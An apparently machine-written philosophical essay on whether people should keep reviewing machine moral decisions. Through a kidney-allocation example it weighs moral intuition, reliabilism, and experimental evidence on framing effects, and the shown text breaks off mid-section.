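# Moral intuition and machine procedures: whether people should keep reviewing moral decisions

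## The case for human review and the objection to it

Human review means that a person checks a machine's output and can change it before it takes effect. The question of when to require it arises wherever machines help with morally weighty decisions. *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Graff, 2024) lists predictions of reoffending, medical diagnosis, warfare and driving among the tasks for which people use AI systems or propose to. The European Union's AI Act states that the final decision in court "must remain a human-driven activity". Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, thinks this clause is too weak to be effective. One reason people give for such rules is that human moral intuitions pick up something a machine misses.

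Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two possible recipients, Mr Hale and Mrs Osei. The hospital's procedure scores both on tissue match, time on the waiting list and expected years of benefit, and ranks Mr Hale first. A nurse who has looked after both patients for a month feels that the order is wrong. When the surgeon asks why, she cannot say. She accepts that the scores are accurate and the factors sensible, but the feeling does not go away. The hospital could swap the patients, hold the decision for an hour and look again, or go ahead with the ranking. The right choice depends on how much weight her unease deserves.

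A machine procedure turns a description of a case into a verdict or a recommendation. The hospital could use written rules, in which people have set down in advance which facts lead to which result. For instance, a rule might put the patient who has waited longer first unless the other is about to die. The hospital could instead use a statistical formula, which adds up measured factors using weights that an analyst has estimated from past outcomes, such as how long earlier recipients lived. Or it could use a trained model, often a neural network, which has extracted patterns from many example cases. People may be unable to write those patterns down.

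### What kind of thing the nurse has

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, defined moral intuition as the "sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", with a feeling of good or bad attached and no awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or inferred anything. His opening example is a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and come to no harm. Most people who hear the story condemn the pair at once and only then look for a reason. They bring up inbreeding, remember the contraception, try emotional damage, remember that there was none, and many finish by saying that they just know it is wrong. The nurse is in much the same position. Haidt said he was describing how people judge, not how they ought to. He counted both intuition and reasoning as cognition, but with intuition only the result reaches awareness.

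Philosophers also distinguish an impression from a settled belief. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. *Intuitionism in Ethics*, Bedke's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a common view on which intuitions are "seemings" of this sort. On this view, a claim can strike a person as true even if she declines to believe it. So the nurse can feel that the order is wrong while believing, on reflection, that it is right. A hospital can therefore ask her to report the impression without asking her to endorse it.

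Ethical intuitionists hold that moral knowledge can start from intuitions. W. D. Ross thought that basic duties, such as keeping promises, are self-evident. Robert Audi explains that a truth is self-evident if understanding it adequately is enough to justify believing it. Michael Huemer argues that if an act seems wrong to someone, she has some justification for believing that it is wrong, though later evidence can defeat that justification.

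This supports the nurse less than she might hope. Ross denied that the right answer is self-evident when duties conflict, as they do when two people need the same kidney. He thought people have to use judgement in such cases. Justification in Huemer's sense also does not require reliability, meaning the share of a person's judgements that are correct in the conditions where she makes them. As Bedke points out, if a demon were deceiving someone about everything, she would still be justified, on Huemer's principle, in believing what seemed true to her. But the hospital needs to know how often the nurse is right.

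### The argument for keeping her

The argument for review from intuition has three premises.

1. Human moral intuition responds to morally relevant features of a case, including features that the person cannot name.
2. Machines cannot learn to respond to those features.
3. A person who reviews a machine's verdicts will therefore catch errors that the machine makes.

So human review should stay.

The core of the case for human review is that moral intuition is "not reducible to algorithms", whether these work by rules or by statistical resemblance. The phrase comes from an essay on CCCB Lab, the web magazine of a cultural centre in Barcelona. The essay was online by June 2018, and its author limits this view to the present and claims to be agnostic about future machines. The essay's example is Facebook's removal in 2016 of the photograph of Kim Phúc, a nine-year-old girl running naked from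 a napalm attack in Vietnam, after an automatic filter classed it as possible pornography. The author argues that understanding why the photograph is a denunciation of war requires knowing what a soldier is and how a child feels when fire falls from the sky. That seems right about the photograph, but the episode is weak evidence for human review. By the essay's own account, people at Facebook considered the filter's classification and let it stand, and the company defended the removal until a newspaper, the Norwegian government and thousands of users protested.

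Graff gives a fuller philosophical version of premises 1 and 2. He calls the capacity they describe moral sensitivity, a practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how. He thinks it works more like perception than inference, and that no finite set of rules could capture it. In one of his examples, a care robot must decide whether to tell the family when an elderly patient refuses his medicine. The answer depends on whether the patient is thinking clearly and whether the family is overbearing, and a family can be overbearing in any number of ways. Trained models do not need anyone to write the rules, so Graff argues instead that they lack the shared human background that lets people see what a moral example is meant to teach.

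Yet Graff does not conclude that a person must review every decision. He thinks machines may be good enough in restricted areas of public morality where sensitivity matters less, and his example of a clearly limited domain is the distribution of medical resources in a given hospital. A reader could therefore accept everything he says about friendship and family and still let the procedure decide who gets the kidney.

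Haidt's table comparing intuition with reasoning offers little evidence for or against premise 2, because he drew the contrasts from general psychology, not from any test of a machine on moral cases. He describes intuition as dependent on the brain and body that house it, and reasoning as something that could move to any machine that follows rules, which might support the premise. But he also lists pattern matching and parallel distributed processing as marks of intuition, and those terms describe a neural network rather well.

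### An unreliable guess, or a trained one

Critics of intuition dispute premise 1. Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, cite the philosopher Peter Singer for the view that moral intuition is a store of misinformation and bias without rational support. Bedke reports that even Huemer, who defends intuitions, names culture, evolutionary pressure, self-interest and strong emotion as influences on them. Haidt describes research in which people credit the good-looking with kindness and good character, and he cites the rule of thumb "I agree with people I like". The nurse may simply like Mrs Osei more than Mr Hale. Her unease would feel the same to her if that were its only source, and since she cannot give a reason for it, nobody can check whether the reason is a good one.

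Defenders of intuition grant much of this. Van Grunsven wants judges to keep meeting defendants in person because she thinks that perceiving someone as an individual with a history is part of judging them well, but she concedes that such perception is always open to bias. She cites a finding that employers won 92% of court cases under the Americans with Disabilities Act in its first ten years. The Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and she treats the finding as a sign that the way judges saw disabled people undermined the law. That may be so, but the figure alone cannot show how many of the rulings were mistaken, because weak claims also lose.

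Allman and Woodward hold that intuition is a product of learning and deserves weight when it comes from the right sort of learning. They neither defend nor condemn it wholesale. I will call an intuition that deserves weight a trained estimate, meaning a quick judgement that has been shaped by feedback on earlier cases and is better than chance but still fallible.

In effect, they treat intuition as a quick estimate, trained by feedback on earlier cases, that is better than chance but fallible.

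Their leading example, taken from the psychologist Gary Klein, also involves a nurse. In a neonatal intensive care unit, a novice nurse was looking after a premature baby she thought was stable. She had noticed that the baby was rather lethargic and that the baby's temperature had dropped, though it was still in the normal range. A more experienced nurse thought that the baby "just looked funny". This second nurse saw mottled skin and a rounded belly, questioned the novice, and told the doctor that the baby was in serious trouble. The baby had early sepsis and would probably have died without immediate treatment. The experienced nurse's judgment drew on many earlier cases in which she had looked at a baby, formed an opinion, and then learned from tests whether she was right.

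The nurse had probably learned much that she could not have stated as a rule. Haidt's participants could not explain their judgements either, so an inability to explain a judgement is weak evidence for or against it. The difference is that test results had been correcting the nurse for years, and it is hard to think what would have corrected the participants.

Sepsis is a medical fact, but premise 1 is about moral features. Allman and Woodward describe a patient whose emotional responses had been impaired by frontal brain damage early in life. She watched a concentration camp survivor tell how he and two other boys had promised to stick together, and how soldiers shot one of them when he began to limp, while the other two were too frightened to protest. She thought the survivor felt pain, anger and sadness, whereas people without such damage put guilt and shame among his strongest emotions.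 On a scale from −5 to 5 she rated the boys' conduct a 2, because either three people would die or just one. Her explanation left out the promise. This is a single patient, and her verdict on the boys may be correct, but she seems to have missed considerations that most people feel at once.

Allman and Woodward add that an intuition deserves no weight if morally relevant factors played no part in shaping it. The transplant nurse has probably had years of feedback about which patients are getting worse and which are more frightened than they admit, but no test result has ever shown her that a ranking was unfair. Her unease therefore deserves more weight if it is about Mr Hale's state of mind than if it is about who deserves the kidney, and she may not know which it is.

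### How the premises come apart

If the unease comes from Mrs Osei's charm, premise 1 fails in this case. The procedure may still be unable to ever learn to respond as the nurse does, but here that would be an advantage.

In a second version of the story, the nurse has noticed, without putting it into words, that Mr Hale does not want the operation and is hiding this from his family. She is responding to something that matters. Whether a machine could learn to respond to it is a separate question, since a model may miss it only because nobody recorded it. The hospital could add a private conversation about consent to its intake and record the answer. Until it does, the nurse catches an error that the procedure makes, so premise 3 can be true while premise 2 is false. Review in practice needs only the weaker claim that the machine now in use does not respond to the feature.

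Premise 3 can also fail when intuition is informative and machines cannot learn what it tracks, because the reviewer may defer to the machine. Van Grunsven borrows the legal scholar Andrea Roth's term "false humanization" for the mistaken assumption that any human involvement is a safeguard, when people who work with a machine often accept its output.

The reviewer may also step in too often. Suppose the hospital makes 1,000 two-patient rankings and gets 50 wrong. The nurse feels uneasy at 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, so her unease is evidence of an error. But if she swaps the patients every time she feels it, she corrects 30 rankings and spoils 190, and the errors rise from 50 to 210. With a much worse procedure that gets 400 wrong, she corrects 240 and spoils 120, and the errors fall to 280. In general, let *p* be the share of rankings that are wrong, *h* the share of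 wrong rankings at which she feels uneasy, and *f* the share of right rankings at which she does. Swapping whenever she feels uneasy reduces errors only if *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*. For this nurse, the procedure must get more than a quarter of its rankings wrong. If her unease leads to a second look instead of a swap, false alarms take time but don't send kidneys to the wrong patients, provided that the second look distinguishes them from true alarms.

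People also defend review for reasons other than accuracy. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) imagines machines that are competent moral agents without being conscious, and argues that people should still make some decisions, though not because they make them better. In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) emphasizes having someone to hold responsible. Another reason is public acceptance. Bigman and Gray found people averse to machines making life-and-death choices in medicine, law, driving and war, according to Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass*. A hospital could keep the nurse for any of these reasons even if her intuition were worthless as evidence, but it would still have to take into account the patients who lose a kidney when she is wrong.

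## Deciding what would count as a correct moral judgement

To find out how often the nurse is wrong, the hospital has to be able to recognise a wrong ranking. The example of 1,000 rankings assumed that 50 were wrong, but no real hospital starts with such a number. A weather forecaster can check the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, she can also check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when she forecast a 70% chance. No later event shows that Mrs Osei should have had the kidney. Even if she lived for thirty years with it while Mr Hale died waiting, people could still disagree about who had the better claim.

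Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, contrasts moral decisions with an experiment on choosing a home. Ap Dijksterhuis gave people 48 pieces of information about four apartments in Amsterdam and asked them to rate each one. He could score the ratings because he had given one apartment mostly good features and another mostly bad ones. Musschenga thinks the same design could work for a moral decision if people agreed on the criteria. Doctors who agree that a donor heart should go to the patient who needs it most could score each candidate's need and compare quick verdicts with the scores. But he considers this case unusual. People do not agree on the criteria for genetically modifying animals to produce medicines, for example, so nobody can establish afterwards whether an intuitive verdict was better than a reasoned one. Even the heart case may be less settled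 than he suggests, because one of his candidates looks after three young children and another is addicted to drugs, and doctors who agree that need decides the matter could still disagree about whether either fact affects need.

### What people mean by a guess

Critics who call intuition a guess may mean that it does no better than chance. If the nurse tossed a coin to choose between two patients, she would be right about half the time, and only by luck. Philosophers widely agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* lists several who say so.

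People also use the word for an estimate that is better than chance, such as a guess that a stranger is about forty. Allman and Woodward's trained intuitions are estimates of this kind, although some may be very good ones.

Finally, an answer can look like a guess because the person who gives it cannot say what she based it on, even if she is nearly always right. Philosophers' stock example is the chicken sexer. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as early as possible, but at a day old the two look almost the same. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that professionals can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than a second. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that many of them say they have no idea how they decide. One sexer said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was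 a cockerel".

People can check the sexers' accuracy by cutting open a doubtful chick and looking at its sex organs. In the 1960s one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each correct answer and charged them 35 cents for each error, so a sexer who got one chick in 36 wrong would have earned nothing.

Biederman and Shiffrar also put much of the skill into words. They watched a man who had sexed 55 million chicks and asked him to mark the important region on a set of photographs. The sexes differed mainly in the shape of a tiny bump, which is rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. People with no experience averaged 60.5% on 18 photographs, most of which showed rare and difficult types. After about a minute with a sheet that explained the difference, they averaged 84%. A group that took the test twice without the sheet did not improve. Horsey concludes that experts rely on particular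 cues without being aware of it, much as skilled readers use individual letters while feeling that they read whole words.

So the nurse may have reasons that someone else could put into words, even though she cannot. But Biederman and Shiffrar knew the sex of every chick in their photographs, whereas anyone writing a similar instruction sheet for fairness would have no list of correct answers to work from.

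### Whether being right is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who is reliably right but can't give reasons has knowledge. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), this theory holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields a high share of true beliefs. The threshold is left vague, somewhere below 100% and well above 50%. The believer does not need to understand the process or even know that it is reliable. On this view, the sexer's belief that a chick is male is justified, but a hunch is not, because hunches are so often false.

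Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence either way about whether he, or anyone, has such a power. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but BonJour thinks Norman is not justified in holding it because, as far as he can tell, nothing supports it. BonJour's position is a form of internalism, which Hauptli (2013) explains in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge* as the view that everything that justifies a belief must be accessible to the person who holds it.

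Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman later proposed that people judge a belief by comparing its source with mental lists of sources they have found reliable or unreliable. On this account, Norman seems unjustified because clairvoyance resembles sources on the unreliable list, so reliabilists can explain the intuition without accepting BonJour's view of justification. Jack Lyons instead adds a condition to the theory. To be justified, a belief that does not rest on inference must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, and Norman's power seems not to have developed this way. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo argues that BonJour's objections depend on a questionable idea of what it is to be rational and responsible.

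The hospital does not need to settle this. A working chick sexer can't explain how she tells male chicks from female, but unlike Norman, she has years of pay slips as evidence that she can. The hospital could likewise trust the nurse because of her record, even if she had never seen it herself. There is no such record for questions of fairness, so even if she were never wrong about them, the hospital, like Norman, would have no evidence of that reliability.

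It would also have to decide which track record to look at. Her unease about Mr Hale counts as a nurse's hunch, as one of her own hunches, and as one of her hunches about patients who hide their wishes, and each class may have a different success rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Birdwatchers learn to recognise a species by its overall look, and Horsey tells of a crowd of them who gathered to see a distant wading bird that nobody could identify. When it came closer, it proved to be a very common species that had lost its tail, and the watchers had developed their skill on birds with tails.

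### Substitutes for an answer key

Consistency is the easiest substitute to test. Suppose the nurse ranks the same 100 pairs of patients twice, some months apart and with the descriptions reworded, and reverses herself on 20 of them. If each pair has one right answer, one of her two verdicts on each of those 20 pairs must be wrong. At least 20 of her 200 verdicts are therefore wrong, so she is right at most 90% of the time. In general, someone who reverses a share *r* of her verdicts is wrong at least *r*/2 of the time, and we can calculate this without an answer key. The calculation does not apply to pairs of patients with equally strong claims, because reversing a verdict on them is not an error.

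The hospital would also have to decide whether she sees cases alone or side by side. In an interview in *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?* (Voorhoeve, 2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that people chose different punishments for business fraud when they judged it alone than when they compared it with bodily injury. He thought comparison gave people a better chance of a consistent view, but noted that people face problems one at a time in everyday life.

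A perfect score for consistency is little evidence that moral judgements are correct. A rule that always favours the taller patient is perfectly consistent. Any fixed formula gives the same output for the same input, so it would score higher on consistency than almost any person, even if its weights were foolish.

The hospital can learn more from agreement among judges, provided that they make their mistakes independently. Suppose two nurses each judge 70% of pairs correctly, and their errors are independent. They will both be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree they will be right in about 84% of cases. But judges often share a source of error. Biederman and Shiffrar showed photographs of chicks to five professional sexers, who averaged 72% correct. If their errors had been independent and the pictures equally hard, all five would have misjudged the same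 picture less than once in 500 pictures. In fact all five called one female a male, because her bump looked rounded in the photograph. A shared culture could similarly lead all the judges to the same moral mistake.

If a moral question has one right answer, disagreement shows that somebody is wrong, but only if everyone is answering the same question. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh (2021) re-examined experiments by James Andow about a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander in front of it. In one experiment, only 72% of participants agreed that the bystander's death counts against pushing him. Dabbagh suspected that some of the others thought the question was whether pushing him was wrong overall. When he ruled out that reading, about 90% agreed, roughly the share who could work out which of three people was the shortest. Much of the apparent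 moral disagreement probably came from misunderstanding the question.

People can also test a quick verdict by reflecting on it. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a method called reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her verdicts on particular cases with the principles that seem to govern them, and revises either until they support each other. Kahneman described a survey in which Canadians were offended that car insurance costs more in areas with many accidents, because they felt that only the driver's own behaviour should matter. But they also accepted that people should pay according to their chance of being in an accident, including one they did not cause, and could see that this chance depends on where they live. Kahneman thought that people could learn to see the first intuition as mistaken.

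The fact that a judgement survives reflection is weaker evidence that it is correct. Kahneman compared people who explain their intuitions to someone who opens a window because of a hypnotist's suggestion and then says that the room felt warm. The nurse, too, might think hard and come up with a respectable reason that had nothing to do with her unease. Voorhoeve replied that philosophers go on to check whether the supposed reason also fits their verdicts on other cases. That is a safeguard, but it doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion. Voorhoeve suggested that pushing the bystander seems wrong because it uses him as a means without his consent. Kahneman also found the act "deeply repugnant", but thought that no sensible rule produced the feeling or could justify it. He expected people to reach different equilibria depending on the intuitions they started from and the rhetoric they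 used. Goldman's theory has a related limit, since reasoning justifies a conclusion only if it starts from justified beliefs.

The hospital could also collect a calibration set of clear cases and score both the nurse and the procedure on it, much as an engineer checks a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water. Dabbagh's examples of moral claims that intuitionists regard as self-evident include that it is wrong to torture someone for amusement or to pay people unequally for the same job, other things being equal. A transplant unit might add that nobody should receive an organ they have refused. A process that gets such a case wrong has a serious fault. If it gets all of 100 such cases right, the hospital can be about 95% confident that it errs on no more than 3% of cases like these. But cases are chosen for the set because they are easy, and the hospital wants help with hard ones. Many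 of the examples also concern whether a single fact counts for or against an act, whereas the nurse has to weigh several such facts against each other. Even experts change their minds about which claims are self-evident, as Ross did when he first thought it self-evident that pleasure is good in itself and later thought the opposite self-evident.

The hospital can check the factual parts of a decision by waiting to see what happens. The procedure predicts how many years a patient will gain, and the nurse may predict that Mr Hale will stop taking his medicine. Records will eventually provide evidence about both predictions, but the hospital will never learn how long the patient who missed out would have lived with the kidney, a gap the weather forecaster does not face. Nor can the hospital use survival records to determine how much an extra year of life should count against an extra year on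 the waiting list.

### Checking intuitions with intuitions

All of these standards except outcomes rely on moral judgement at some point. Someone has to decide whether rewording a case changed anything morally important, whether a case is clear enough to go into the set, or whether a principle is too implausible to keep. A sceptic can therefore object that the hospital is checking intuitions against other intuitions, and that if they were all wrong, the tests would never reveal it.

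Defenders of moral intuition reply that checks on perception are circular too. A man who doubts his eyes looks again, reaches out a hand or reads an instrument, and each of these checks uses the senses. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them, yet few people conclude that seeing is worthless. Huemer's principle about what seems true covers sensory experiences and memories as well as intuitions, as Musschenga explains. A person can also fail a circular test, as a nurse does when she reverses her own rankings.

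The comparison with perception answers the charge that circularity alone discredits intuition. But perception has support that moral intuition lacks. Sight and touch work by different physical routes, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Perception also supports predictions that could fail but mostly succeed, and scientists can explain well how light from an object gives the eye information about it. Moral intuition has no second sense to check it, and philosophers have no agreed account of how a moral fact could cause an intuition.

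Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that nobody is entitled to rely on a moral intuition without independent support, because so many influences distort intuitions, including the wording of a case. Musschenga is more lenient. He thinks people may provisionally trust an intuition if they know what could distort it and are willing to reconsider it when there is evidence that something has. The nurse could meet this condition by admitting that she likes Mrs Osei and asking herself whether that explains her unease. The hospital would then have better grounds for listening to her, though it still would not know how often she was right.

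### The argument from evolution

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street raised a difficulty for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. She starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Ancestors who thought their children's survival mattered a great deal tended to look after them, and so left more descendants. She then asks realists how this influence relates to the moral facts.

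If natural selection shaped human values with no relation to moral truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if many of them were correct. A realist could say instead that selection favoured people who grasped moral truths because grasping them helped people to survive. Street regards this as a scientific hypothesis, and a poor one. People who value their children feed and protect them, which explains why the attitude spread whether or not children matter. Street concludes that realism is false. If moral truth depends on human attitudes, she sees no coincidence to explain.

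David Enoch gave a realist reply in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010), which assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If it is, then because selection pushed people towards judgements that promoted survival, their judgements will tend to agree with the moral facts, even though neither caused the other. The obvious objection is that this assumption is itself a moral claim, which selection would have led people to believe whether or not it was true. A realist can answer that nobody can defend a whole way of forming beliefs without relying on some of those beliefs, which is also the point at issue in the dispute about perception. Enoch's argument also supports only a rough match between people's judgements and the moral facts. Selection may well have favoured partiality to relatives and distrust of outsiders, which are poor guides for allocating kidneys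 among strangers.

Street's argument gives the hospital no reason to prefer the procedure to the nurse. A model trained on nurses' verdicts is trained on attitudes that evolution helped to shape, and the people who write rules have such attitudes too. A formula can predict survival without making a moral judgement, but somebody decided that years of survival should determine who gets an organ.

### Reliability without independent moral facts

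If there are no moral facts independent of human attitudes, reliability can still mean the share of judgements that are correct, but correctness needs another definition. One option is to call a verdict correct if it matches what the person, or her community, would accept after careful reflection with full information. Reflective equilibrium is then part of what makes a verdict right, whereas for a realist it is only evidence that the verdict is right. The hospital could estimate the nurse's reliability by having a panel study a sample of her cases at length and counting how often her first impression matched the panel's conclusions.

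The hospital would have to choose the panel, and if Kahneman is right that reflection has no unique end point, another panel might give her a different score. The hospital could report only that she is reliable by the standards of, say, its transplant committee and the patients it consulted. Error theorists, who think that no moral claim is true, would say that even this concedes too much. They would allow a hospital to measure how well a process serves the aims the hospital has adopted, but not to call the result moral accuracy.

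A moral realist and someone who thinks morality depends on attitudes could run nearly all the same tests. They would disagree about whether everyone could reflect perfectly and still be wrong. The table shows what we would learn if the nurse or the procedure failed each standard.

| Standard | What a failure would establish |
|---|---|
| Consistency | At least one of the conflicting verdicts is wrong, unless the claims are equally strong |
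| Agreement among independent judges | At least one judge is wrong, if all understood the question alike and it has one right answer |
| Reflective equilibrium | The verdict conflicts with principles or other verdicts that the judge is less willing to give up |
| Calibration set of clear cases | The process goes wrong even where nearly everyone agrees, or the case did not belong in the set |
| Outcomes | The process makes factual errors; its moral weights may still be sound |

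## Measuring how far moral judgements change with wording, order and time

The hospital can test consistency without knowing which verdicts are correct, and psychologists have run such tests on tens of thousands of people. They usually change something that should make no difference, such as the wording of a case or the order in which people read several cases, and check whether the verdicts change. They call such a change a framing effect. Other researchers ask the same people the same question again days later. Either kind of experiment can show that people must be wrong at least some of the time, but any estimate of how often depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

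### The disease problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example of a wording effect in 1981. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reprints it in full. Participants read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and that officials could adopt one of two programmes. One group saw the programmes' results described as lives saved, the other as deaths.

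| | Wording in terms of lives saved | Wording in terms of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Gamble | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do |
| Share who chose the sure option | 72% | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so the sure option has the same outcome in both columns. So does the gamble.

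Suppose that exactly one option is right. If it is the sure option, 28% of the first group and 78% of the second chose wrongly, an average of 53%. If it is the gamble, 72% and 22% chose wrongly, an average of 47%. Either way, the average error is at least 47%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

Only part of that error comes from the wording. If 47% of people had chosen the sure option in both groups, there would have been no framing effect, but at least 47% would still have been wrong because people disagreed. The gap between the groups guarantees a smaller error, averaging at least 25% across the two wordings. It implies that at least 50 in every 100 people would have chosen differently had they read the other version, and each of them would be wrong under one of the two.

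If both options are permissible, someone can pick the sure option on Monday and the gamble on Tuesday without making a mistake. An average of 200 people survive under either programme, so a person who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer one to the other. She would be mistaken only if she thought the option she turned down was wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether people thought this, because Tversky and Kahneman asked them which programme they would favour.

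Some critics also deny that the two wordings mean the same thing. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On those readings, the sure option really would be better in the first version than in the second. McDonald and colleagues regard this reply as controversial and think people would have to assess it case by case.

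### The argument from framing effects

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to argue that moral intuitions need independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in five steps, given below in slightly simpler words.

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and they ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified without confirmation by inference.
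2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in any circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that they are.
5. So, in those circumstances, moral intuitions are not justified without confirmation by inference.

A person has confirmation by inference when she can support her verdict with something else she believes. The transplant nurse would have it if she could name a fact about Mr Hale that the procedure had left out, or point to a record of earlier hunches that had turned out well. The argument therefore implies that the hospital shouldn't swap two patients because of her unease alone, but not that it should ignore her. Holding the decision for an hour to look for a reason would be sensible.

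Demaree-Cotton accepts step 1 for the sake of argument but objects to step 2. If a change of wording altered one verdict in a thousand, moral intuitions would be subject to a framing effect but still very reliable. On her definition, a frame determines a judgement when changing the frame alone would have led the person to make an inconsistent judgement. Intuitions are then unreliable only if frames are likely enough to determine them, so step 3 must be the claim that this likelihood is high in many circumstances.

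So the dispute is about what error rate is acceptable. Sinnott-Armstrong does not set an exact threshold, but he thinks a belief is clearly unjustified if the believer should put its chance of being wrong as high as 45%. A hospital would want a far lower limit. McDonald and colleagues say that how much unreliability people should tolerate depends on how much harm the errors do.

### How large the effect of wording is

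McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues pooled the published experiments that compare a positive wording of a moral case with a negative one. They found 109 articles reporting 146 experiments on 49,564 participants. Most of the experiments used a separate group for each wording. In these, the average effect size was *d* = 0.50, meaning that the two groups' average answers differed by half a standard deviation.

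This figure is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. McDonald and colleagues saw signs of this bias in their data. Small studies with small effects were scarce, and a suspicious number of results lay right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. To correct for the bias, they used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until the small effects balance the large ones. Adding 93 of these lowered the estimate to *d* = 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). The method assumes that unpublished studies account for the imbalance. If small experiments found larger effects for some other reason, the true figure would be higher than 0.22.

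If opinion on a case is evenly divided overall and answers follow a bell curve, *d* = 0.22 means that changing the wording would move approval from about 46% to about 54%. At least nine people in every 100 would answer differently under the other wording. If the case has one right answer, those people must be wrong under one of the two wordings, so the average error rate across both is at least about 4%. With *d* = 0.50, approval would move from about 40% to about 60%, and the minimum error rate would be about 10%. People may also make many other errors that no change of wording would reveal.

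The disease problem is an extreme example. Approval of the sure option moved by 50 percentage points in the original experiment. In the experiments that repeated the problem unchanged, the average effect was *d* = 0.55, or about 22 points for a case that divides people evenly.

About 85% of the effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues pooled also came from the disease problem or from adaptations that changed the number of lives or replaced the disease with another catastrophe. The adaptations produced an average effect of 0.53, but the average falls to 0.46 when the few scenarios unrelated to the disease problem are included. If every effect size counts equally, those unrelated scenarios averaged a little under 0.3, before any correction for unpublished studies. So 0.50 is a fair summary of how people respond to one kind of gamble with lives, but perhaps not of how they respond to moral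 cases generally.

McDonald and colleagues found no sign that people take more care when lives are at stake. The average was 0.51 for scenarios that put human lives at risk and 0.43 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Students and non-students did not differ reliably. Academic training does not seem to help either, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found framing and order effects of much the same size even in people with a lot of expertise on the issues.

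The same choice of wording arises in the nurse's work. A screen could show her that 90% of kidneys like this one still work after a year, or that 10% have failed by then. Whoever designs the screen decides which version she reads, and so may influence her before she has thought about either patient.

### How many verdicts survive

Demaree-Cotton reviewed mostly different experiments and reached a more optimistic conclusion. She left out the disease problem because choosing a programme is not the same as judging that it is right. Most of the experiments she included varied the order of cases.

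In one study, Haidt and Jonathan Baron asked people about a man called Nick who lies about a defect when selling a used car. The defect makes a third of cars from that year break down at 50,000 miles, and this one has done 40,000. The buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend, depending on the version. Of the people who read about the stranger first, 88% rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger, compared with only 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton took the 22-point difference as the chance that the order had determined a person's answer, and concluded that 78% of people would have answered the same way in either order.

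She did this for 30 statistically significant framing effects and found that, on average, about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same. She is inclined to think this is reliable enough for at least initial justification, and it is far better than the 55% that Sinnott-Armstrong would regard as too low.

McDonald and colleagues object that the difference between two groups does not equal the share of people who would change their minds. Suppose 50% of people approve of an act under each wording. The difference between the groups would be zero, but every person could still switch after reading the other version, half from approval to disapproval and half the reverse.

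In the car experiment, at least 22% of people (88% − 66%) would switch their judgement if the order changed. The true share is 22% only if nobody switches against the general trend. Up to 34% could say that the lie to a friend is worse only when they read about the stranger first, and up to 12% only when they read about the friend first. The two groups would still give 88% and 66%, but 46% of people would be switchers. The experiment therefore shows that between 54% and 78% of the judgements would survive a change of order. Demaree-Cotton's average of 80% is the most favourable reading of her data. However, she counted only statistically significant effects, which makes framing look more powerful than if she had included the experiments that found no significant effect.

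Even if 80% of verdicts do stay the same, they need not be correct, and if there is one right answer, the 20% that change imply an average error rate of at least 10%. The two sides are closer on the numbers than their conclusions suggest, because *d* = 0.50 is a difference of about 20 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. They disagree about whether errors on that scale mean that people should stop trusting an intuition until they have found support for it.

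### Showing both versions to the same person

To find out who changes their judgement, researchers have to show both versions to the same people. Only 19 of the articles McDonald and colleagues collected used this design. The average effect in those articles was *d* = 0.67, but it isn't comparable with 0.50 because the calculation divides by a different standard deviation.

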